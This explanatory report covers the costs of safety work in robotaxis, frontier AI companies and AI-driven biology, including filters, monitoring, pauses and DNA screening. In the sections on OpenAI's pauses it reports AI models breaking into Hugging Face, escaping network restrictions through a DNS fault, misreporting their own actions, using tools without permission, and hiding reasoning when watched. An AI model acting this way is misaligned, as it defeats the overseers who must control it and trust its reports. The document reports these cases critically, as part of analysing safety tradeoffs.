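The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes Waymo as the virtually undisputed leader in robotaxis. According to a California State Assembly document, it is the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state. Cruise no longer competes with it, and Uber gave up its own driverless programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Waymo may have won because it was more cautious, as one would expect if safety is part of the product.

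The comparison does not prove this. Waymo had a head start and a parent company rich enough to pay for years of development with little revenue. It was also lucky in some of its accidents, such as the one in January 2026 when one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica and the injuries were minor. Waymo has not always been cautious, either. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that the company had made its cars drive more aggressively. In August 2026, Waymo expanded its service area only a month after returning to the freeways.

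There is a stronger case for candour than for slowness. In 2023 the DMV took away all of Cruise's driverless permits after a dispute over what the company had disclosed. In 2026 it found that Waymo's cars were a danger on freeways, but banned them only there. Waymo publishes its mileage and enough information about its crashes for outsiders to check its claims, so the regulator had more reason to trust it elsewhere. But the incidents also differed, since a Cruise car had dragged someone and no Waymo car had. With only two companies to compare, we can't tell whether candour or the difference in incidents explains the DMV's decisions.

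Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said that society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are open about safety. What happened to Cruise suggests that openness is necessary, but nobody knows whether it would be enough.

### Does delay cost lives?

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, every month of delay leaves people driving more trips that the cars could have made more safely. Waymo estimated in an earlier update that its cars prevented a serious-injury crash about every eight days, when they were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, keeping them off the road for six months would lead to about 23 more serious-injury crashes. Waymo also cites a model from the research organisation RAND, in which deploying cars only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

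This argument assumes that robotaxis replace human driving. If they also attract people who would have walked or taken a train, or drive around empty between passengers, they add traffic. But Waymo's injury rate is so low that its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Even if the human injury rate used for comparison is somewhat too high, extra traffic is unlikely to cancel the benefit.

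A better objection is that early deployment can cause a longer delay later. Suppose launching six months sooner prevents 23 serious crashes but risks a scandal that stops the service for two years, during which it would have prevented 91. Launching early is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a scandal by less than 25 percentage points. As the fleet grows, a shutdown would lead to more deaths, and the acceptable risk would be lower. Cruise's closure did not stop Waymo, so the public lost less than GM did. Now that one company dominates the market, a similar failure would do more harm.

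The argument also applies only where someone has shown that the cars are safer. The evidence is strong for city streets in Waymo's present territory. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer than people "on a limited scale". Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so nobody can say whether the November ban will increase or reduce deaths. Restricting the cars on freeways but not on city streets keeps most of the known benefit.

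Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every driverless car company to report its mileage by month and location, separating trips with a human supervisor from those without. The researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions, which will become impractical as fleets grow. With better reporting, regulators could notice a worsening crash rate sooner and restrict one company, city or type of road without stopping the rest.

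## Frontier AI: what safety work and pauses have cost AI companies

Waymo lost two to three months of freeway service to safety pauses in 2026. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, also held back work or products that year, for between eleven days and about four months. Pauses are the most visible effect of safety work, but it can also reduce models' performance and take up chips and engineers' time.

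### The test scores that InstructGPT lost

OpenAI encountered the alignment tax in 2022 with InstructGPT. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own answers, and the training rewarded the kind they ranked highly. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a much larger GPT-3, but it scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, as Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

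The raters judged whether answers were helpful, so nothing in this training preserved skills they weren't judging. OpenAI responded by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, in which the model had learned to predict text. This restored much of the lost performance, and raters liked the answers as much as before, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. Instruction training for the largest model used only about 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training, so most of Leike's estimate of 5 to 20 percent was presumably for people and data.

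Soon afterwards, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training made small models worse at a wide range of tests, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. It seemed that the loss of capability would disappear as models grew larger. It reappeared in 2025 in models that reason before they answer, and the SAVeR² method then largely removed it. The loss seems to depend more on how developers train a model than on any fixed trade-off between safety and capability.

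### What misuse filters cost

A misuse filter is a separate system that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Developers can also remove dangerous biology from the training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a filter on 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The filter cut the share that worked from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Running the model with the filter took 23.7 percent more computing power, and the refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version had been very hard to break but refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

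Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cut the extra computing to about 1 percent and wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A detector that needs little computing checks every exchange using the model's internal activity, and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Suppose the detector uses 0.1 percent as much computing as the model itself and sends 2 percent of exchanges to a classifier that uses 50 percent as much. The two stages together add 1.1 percent, compared with 50 percent if the classifier checked every exchange.

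A filter's average rate of wrongful refusals can be low even when it often refuses some users. If all the wrongful refusals fell on the 1 percent of requests that concern biology, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean that the filter blocked one in twenty legitimate biology questions. That would be a serious nuisance in a laboratory, but hardly anyone else would notice.

A filter that takes little compute can also delay a product if it isn't good enough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, mentions that the company is withholding some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improve. The company loses sales while it waits, and figures for computing overhead don't include that loss.

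### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Measuring the tax requires a measure of safety, and many of the common ones are poor. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Scores on benchmarks for truthfulness and moral knowledge correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore raise those scores just by building a bigger model, and present the result as progress on safety.

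Other benchmarks showed little correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. In these areas, developers have to work on safety separately. When a safety benchmark correlates closely with capability, an improvement on it can still be valuable, since a patient who asks for medical advice is safer with a model that makes fewer mistakes. But the improvement is not evidence of a low safety tax, because the developer may not have spent anything on safety to get it.

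Some of the same researchers followed this up in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It measures a model's beliefs, then tests whether the model contradicts them under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. OpenAI had the same problem in September 2026, when its next flagship model turned out to be more deceptive than the one it was meant to replace.

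### Chips and engineers

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, as the team broke up, that the team had never received that much. Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had struggled to get computing power. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised amount would quickly have become a smaller share of the company's total computing power. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, 20 percent of this year's supply is 5 percent of next year's.

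OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives figures from the company's actual work. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. Detectors inside the model check every token (roughly, every word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

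How much the 20 percent overhead slows research depends on how much of the company's research is monitored. If all of it were monitored and the chip supply stayed the same, the research itself would get 100/120, or 83 percent, of the computing it had before. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing for research doubles its pace, so this would slow research by about 9 percent. That is an upper limit, because the requirement covers only certain work by the stronger models, mostly training and testing in which they use tools. The two-stage filters suggest that the computing needed for monitoring may also fall.

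Engineers' time is harder to measure. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. If the sprint lasted a month and the projects were of similar size, OpenAI would have lost about a week of production engineering.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The sprint followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research projects where they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the projects one at a time.

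On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other projects were waiting to move to more secure systems. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

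Anthropic held at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model that OpenAI was still training exploited a fault in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get past the company's network restrictions. The model used its limited access to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

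The two pauses add up to 25 days, but OpenAI did not necessarily fall 25 days behind, because the pauses stopped different work and other research continued throughout. However, the large training run and the projects awaiting new security lost additional time that is not included in the 25 days.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The reasons were unrelated to the model that had got onto the internet. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pressing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The interview appears in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*,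 by the blogger thezvi, who notes that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to train it further. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, though they may have received a better one. Most of the spending on GPT-6.1 was probably not wasted, because the base model is the expensive part. This was a modest sacrifice to avoid releasing a model that misled its users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

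OpenAI had been less strict with GPT-6 Astra. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that this model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when it was told that someone was reading. The testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, though it stopped the release of another model because of a bad result. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, inconclusive results will become more common, and a rule that only bad results can delay a model will cause fewer delays and provide less protection.

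OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next stage. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says these requirements slow releases, but not by how much.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the company would use the time to work on security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more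 than a few months ahead of one another (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay cost Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, and Anthropic decides when the safety work is finished. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

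The evidence that the delay was real is stronger. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed.

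Anthropic probably gave up more earlier in the year, when it held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. If all progress stopped for six weeks, about 0.4 of a doubling would be lost, and a model that would otherwise have managed 27-hour tasks would manage only 21-hour ones.

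Lifland (2026) gives a far smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimates differ because Anthropic has not stopped all progress. It has postponed one training run, and its researchers are still running experiments and improving the models they have. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever they have discovered since November, so the new model may be better than the one that would have started on time. What the company loses is mainly the new model's help with research during the weeks when it would otherwise have been available. Suppose that help would have made research 6 percent faster. Going without it for 42 days costs 42 × 0.06, or about two and a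 half days of progress. (I chose 6 percent to match Lifland's result, so this illustrates the mechanism and doesn't confirm the figure.)

Although the postponement is small, the delay gives Anthropic at least six more weeks to decide how to train a model and to set up protections before there is anything to steal. But it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare.

### A wait that applies to every model

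Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. This rule should delay dangerous capabilities for longer, although it sounds weaker. He wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

The table gives the median delay to three milestones if the waits stayed in force while AI took over more and more of the research. The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland.

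| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60-to-90-day wait |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI research fully automated | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for 60 days) |

A 14-day wait slows development more than a single six-week delay because it recurs with each new model. Each model starts helping with its successor two weeks late, so the successor arrives late and then has to wait too. The total delay is limited because researchers continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

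Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent support. Lifland also made the generous assumption that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Each day of waiting postpones superintelligence by 2.6 days under the 14-day rule and by 2.1 days under the 60-day rule. At the lower rate, delaying it by a full year would require waiting nearly six months, or longer if the rate kept falling.

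The rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. A better way to find faults in a model's reasoning, for instance, might help make the model both safer and more capable.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's second pause was in force, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Brockman, for OpenAI, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended but did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

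The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

1. monitoring of what its models can do and how well aligned they are, especially in hacking, biology and chemical threats, with controls to stop them from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets faults fixed;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both.

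The Accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, which might later become law.

Complying with the Accord should take the companies little time. The monitoring uses chips and the audits use staff, but none of the four layers requires a company to slow down, so Gan's race model suggests that the Accord could lower risk without slowing the race. An auditor's bad report might lead a board to delay a model, but that decision is up to the board, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already delaying models without the Accord.

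### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

The companies' main argument against slowing down on their own is that a less careful rival could take their customers, investors and researchers within weeks. OpenAI addressed this concern in its 2025 safety rules, which allow it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly what it was doing.

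Altman and Brockman now argue for common standards, so that the most careful company is not at a disadvantage. They say OpenAI's own pause hurt it competitively, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories were as strict (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). The standards would require proof of adequate safeguards whenever a model passed a set level of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Companies that agreed on a threshold could therefore still disagree about whose models had passed it.

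Amodei is mainly concerned about China. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. In September he proposed that companies in democratic countries first agree on limits among themselves, and that their governments then approach the authoritarian ones. He noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

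ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they depend on American progress. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies seem to close roughly half of that gap by distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

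Cutting the computing power used for research would shrink the United States' lead, but perhaps by less than one would expect. A factor of 16 is four doublings. If each doubling accounts for an equal share of the 13 months, a little over three months, American companies could give up half of their computing power and lose about a quarter of that lead.

The argument is persuasive for a delay of a few months. It is weaker if Chinese companies can steal models before release. It would also be affected by the new defences against distillation, which Anthropic says have shown early evidence of a 90 to 99 percent fall in the data distillers obtain. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to hold it back. ChinaTalk's reply also concerns competition between countries, and does not address the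 possibility that Anthropic would lose ground to an American rival such as OpenAI.

Lifland objects from the other direction, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far more than any American lead could cover. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If that failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI permanently.

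How much time safety work needs matters more here than the exact size of the lead. If a few months are enough, the United States can probably slow down for that long on its own without losing its lead. Amodei's "year or two" is longer than the lead he describes, so his plan seems to require either that China slows down too or that ChinaTalk is right about China's dependence. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The blogger's later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out.

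## AI-designed biology: safeguards where two technologies meet

AI companies' misuse filters check what people ask a chatbot. They do not cover specialised models that generate DNA sequences, or a laboratory that gets a dangerous sequence elsewhere. Progress in AI therefore creates a safety problem in biotechnology that AI companies cannot solve alone, and part of the cost falls on others, including the companies that make DNA to order.

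### What biological design models do

A biological design model learns patterns in the molecules of living things, then uses those patterns to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose a new one. Some of these models design proteins, and others, such as Evo 2, work on whole genomes. The Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. It learned to predict each letter from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.

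Geneticists can use such a model's predictions alone to find harmful mutations. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a mutation that the model rates as improbable is often harmful. Evo 2 could identify damaging mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without being trained for that task.

AI models that predict DNA sequences can also write new ones. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues report the first complete virus genomes designed this way. The viruses are phages, which infect bacteria, and the researchers used the much-studied phage ΦX174 as their template. Gulf News' *Scientists use AI to design living viruses for the first time* reports that the model generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers tested roughly 300, and 16 worked. Some multiplied faster than ΦX174. According to IBTimes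 UK's *First AI to Design Brand New Viruses Leads Scientists to Warn*, a mixture of the new phages suppressed *E. coli* that had become resistant to natural phages, so they might eventually help treat infections that antibiotics cannot.

The team first released these results in September 2025, and *Science* published them in August 2026, so the new viruses in that summer's headlines were the same 16. The work is a smaller step than the headlines suggested. About 95 percent of the tested designs failed, even though the researchers tested only the most promising ones. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not involved, told Gulf News that the viruses remain closely related to ΦX174. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for other virus families.

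### Why better AI means more work for biosecurity

AI may increase the number of people who could make a dangerous virus. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites Kevin Esvelt's estimate that about 30,000 people already have the skills to assemble a virus capable of causing a pandemic. If AI doubled that number, and the newcomers were as likely as the others to try, safeguards would have to halve the share of attempts they let through to keep the danger the same. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) reports that AI models now outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. These results do not prove that a novice with a chatbot could do the work, but they make the shortage of skilled people a less reliable protection.

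AI also makes dangerous DNA harder to recognise. Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most suppliers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. This works less well when a design resembles nothing in nature. Regulation more broadly often relies on lists of organisms and sequences that new designs may not match (Tucholski, 2026).

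DNA suppliers have to improve their checks whenever design models improve. The alignment tax doesn't include this expense, because it covers only what AI developers give up.

### What Evo 2 lost by not seeing some viruses

The developers of Evo 2 excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data but kept phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals, plants and fungi.

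The loss of capability was severe in the excluded area. Brixi and colleagues found that the model predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, they also found no correlation between the model's ratings of mutations and laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked.

Outside that area, the model rivalled the leading protein models on bacterial and human proteins, and it set a new best score for RNA molecules that do not carry instructions for proteins. However, these comparisons are with other developers' models. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical Evo 2 trained with the viruses included could reveal a small loss in performance.

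The exclusion also removed useful knowledge. Gene therapy uses viruses to carry healthy genes into patients' cells, and a model that lacks information about viruses of human cells is a poor tool for designing better carriers. It is also of little use for studying a virus that attacks wheat. A narrower exclusion would have preserved more of this knowledge, but the developers would have had to decide which viruses were harmless, and a model may be able to learn about excluded viruses from related ones left in the data.

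Researchers who make these choices get little official help. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the phage team for limiting its specialised training data to phages, partly because it had done so without guidance.

### Filtering what a language model reads

Language models learn about biology from papers and web pages, so their developers can remove dangerous documents instead of dangerous genomes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. The filter flagged documents that contained certain technical terms, then used a small AI classifier to select which of those to remove. Most documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

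Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss on general tests. The reduction also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. This durability matters most for open models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.

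Filtering limits only what a model learns in training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information included with the question or found by a search tool. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and the result may not hold for frontier models, which might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary textbooks. A general test contains few questions about dangerous pathogens, so it would barely measure how much less useful a filtered model is to a vaccine researcher who needs to ask about them.

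The safety tax was therefore much lower for the language models than for Evo 2. Removing a small fraction of the language models' training text left most of the biology in it intact, whereas Evo 2's developers removed a whole class of organisms with many legitimate uses.

### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening is meant to stop dangerous designs from being made. A supplier checks both the sequence ordered and the customer's identity. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, staff look into the customer's institution and reasons before deciding whether to fill the order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had developed screening software, which suppliers used voluntarily.

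#### The Microsoft study

A team led by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, tested whether this software could recognise toxins that AI had redesigned. The test was a simulation, and nobody made the toxins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, reports that the software missed thousands of the variants. In the ten months after the test, the team worked discreetly on a repair and then sent it to DNA suppliers around the world, according to Microsoft's *researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. The repaired programs caught on average about 97 percent of the variants judged most likely to work as toxins.

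The team found the weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it, and suppliers could install the fix without replacing their whole system. But suppliers were vulnerable while the team worked, and design models kept improving. The 97 percent figure also depends on computer predictions of which variants would work. Checking those predictions in a laboratory would require making the toxins.

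#### What customers and suppliers pay

The screening software is cheap, and several programs are free. Hovde and colleagues, who favour compulsory screening, say that the skilled staff who review suspicious orders cost more. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a week, its software flags 1 percent of them, and each flagged order takes half an hour to review. That is 50 hours of expert work a week. If the supplier makes the software more sensitive and it flags 2 percent, the work doubles to 100 hours and another hundred orders are delayed, nearly all of them legitimate.

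Uncertainty may be a bigger burden than the reviews. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists interviewed by Hovde and colleagues said their biggest burden was not knowing what counts as adequate screening. Scientists could not predict which orders a supplier would question or what documents would satisfy it, and this delayed their work, though Hovde and colleagues do not report by how many days. A common standard could shorten the delay without weakening the checks, so a stricter rule might lower the safety tax here. Suppliers could also give advance clearance to institutions that the government has registered to handle dangerous pathogens.

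Against these costs, Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis that estimates £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on compulsory screening. Most of the benefit comes from preventing disasters that might never happen, so the figure depends on how much screening is assumed to reduce their probability. By that analysis, screening would still pay for itself if it achieved only 29 percent of the assumed benefit.

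A supplier that screens orders also faces the competitive problem seen in the race models. Gammack says that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, while a rival that skips it may win the order. This helps explain why his industry is asking for regulation, since a rule that applied to every supplier would burden them all equally.

### American and European rules in late 2026

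The White House issued a national screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline set by President Trump's executive order of May 2025. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises it. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must:

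- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- check their customers' identities and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine may run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who break its rules, and their institutions, face much the same penalties as under the July 2026 policy on pathogen research.

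Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Esvelt considers some key terms vague and expects much more work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take them back. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. If NIST is late in verifying the software, researchers could face a shortage of approved suppliers, a delay that would come from the rule's administration rather than the screening.

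The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded research. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may screen them all for convenience, but one with only private customers has little reason to. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June and signed by scientists, technologists and former White House officials, called for compulsory screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirement to the whole American market. The Senate version would have the Commerce Department write the rules and NIST provide a place to test biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

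By January 2026, the European Commission had included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The law would not take effect until the European Parliament and the member governments approved it, but it could cover privately funded buyers, which the American policy cannot.

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, without any treaty, to keep their American customers. That incentive is weak for a company that does not sell to American universities.

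### Do the leaks defeat the safeguards?

A safeguard that many people can avoid may burden honest users while barely hindering anyone else. For example, Evo 2's developers published its parameters, training code and data, so other people can train it further and the developers cannot recall it. Screening has a similar weakness, since experts estimate that suppliers still fill about 20 percent of DNA orders without any check.

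As a rough illustration, suppose that suppliers screen 80 percent of orders and catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones they screen. If dangerous orders were spread evenly across screened and unscreened orders, 28 percent of them would get through, made up of the 20 percent that nobody checks and the 8 percent that the checks miss. Better software that caught 97 percent would reduce the total to 22 percent. Screening half of the unchecked orders with the old software would reduce it to 19 percent. In this example, a law that covers more suppliers stops more dangerous orders than a large improvement in the software.

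But a determined buyer would not choose a supplier at random. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, therefore wants to keep buyers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. Its other three goals for 2030 are screening by more than 80 percent of suppliers, reliable detection by 90 percent of them, and cheap, easy access for legitimate customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, admit that recent advances in genome assembly and AI have made current screening insufficient on its own. They are working on better methods, but would give screening a lower priority if it became much less effective.

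Defenders of imperfect safeguards answer that several together stop more attempts than any one alone. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* points out that someone with a digital design still has to obtain the genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it, and each stage is a chance to stop them. If three independent safeguards each stop half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight gets past all three.

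The calculation depends heavily on the layers being independent. If the same skilled half of attackers can get past every layer, three layers stop no more attempts than one. Real safeguards probably fall between these two cases, so it makes sense to choose layers that fail for different reasons. A filtered model hinders people who lack knowledge, and screening hinders people who lack a supplier. Vaccines and well-prepared hospitals help whatever the attacker knows, and also against natural outbreaks, which is why Gronvall wants more money for them. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, also calls for a layered defence before AI-enabled weapons become more advanced.

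Even a temporary safeguard can be worthwhile if people use the time it gives them. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes that evaluators test biological models before release and allow for what a model could learn from additional data. This is the last chance to withhold an open model, because a developer who discovers a danger after people have downloaded it can only warn them.

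### Who is responsible in an automated laboratory?

In an automated laboratory, robots move the samples, run the experiments and record the results. Some laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet, and an AI system can choose each experiment based on the results of the last one. Automation can speed up drug research, but it weakens another protection, because the customer no longer needs the manual skill that Esvelt's 30,000 people have.

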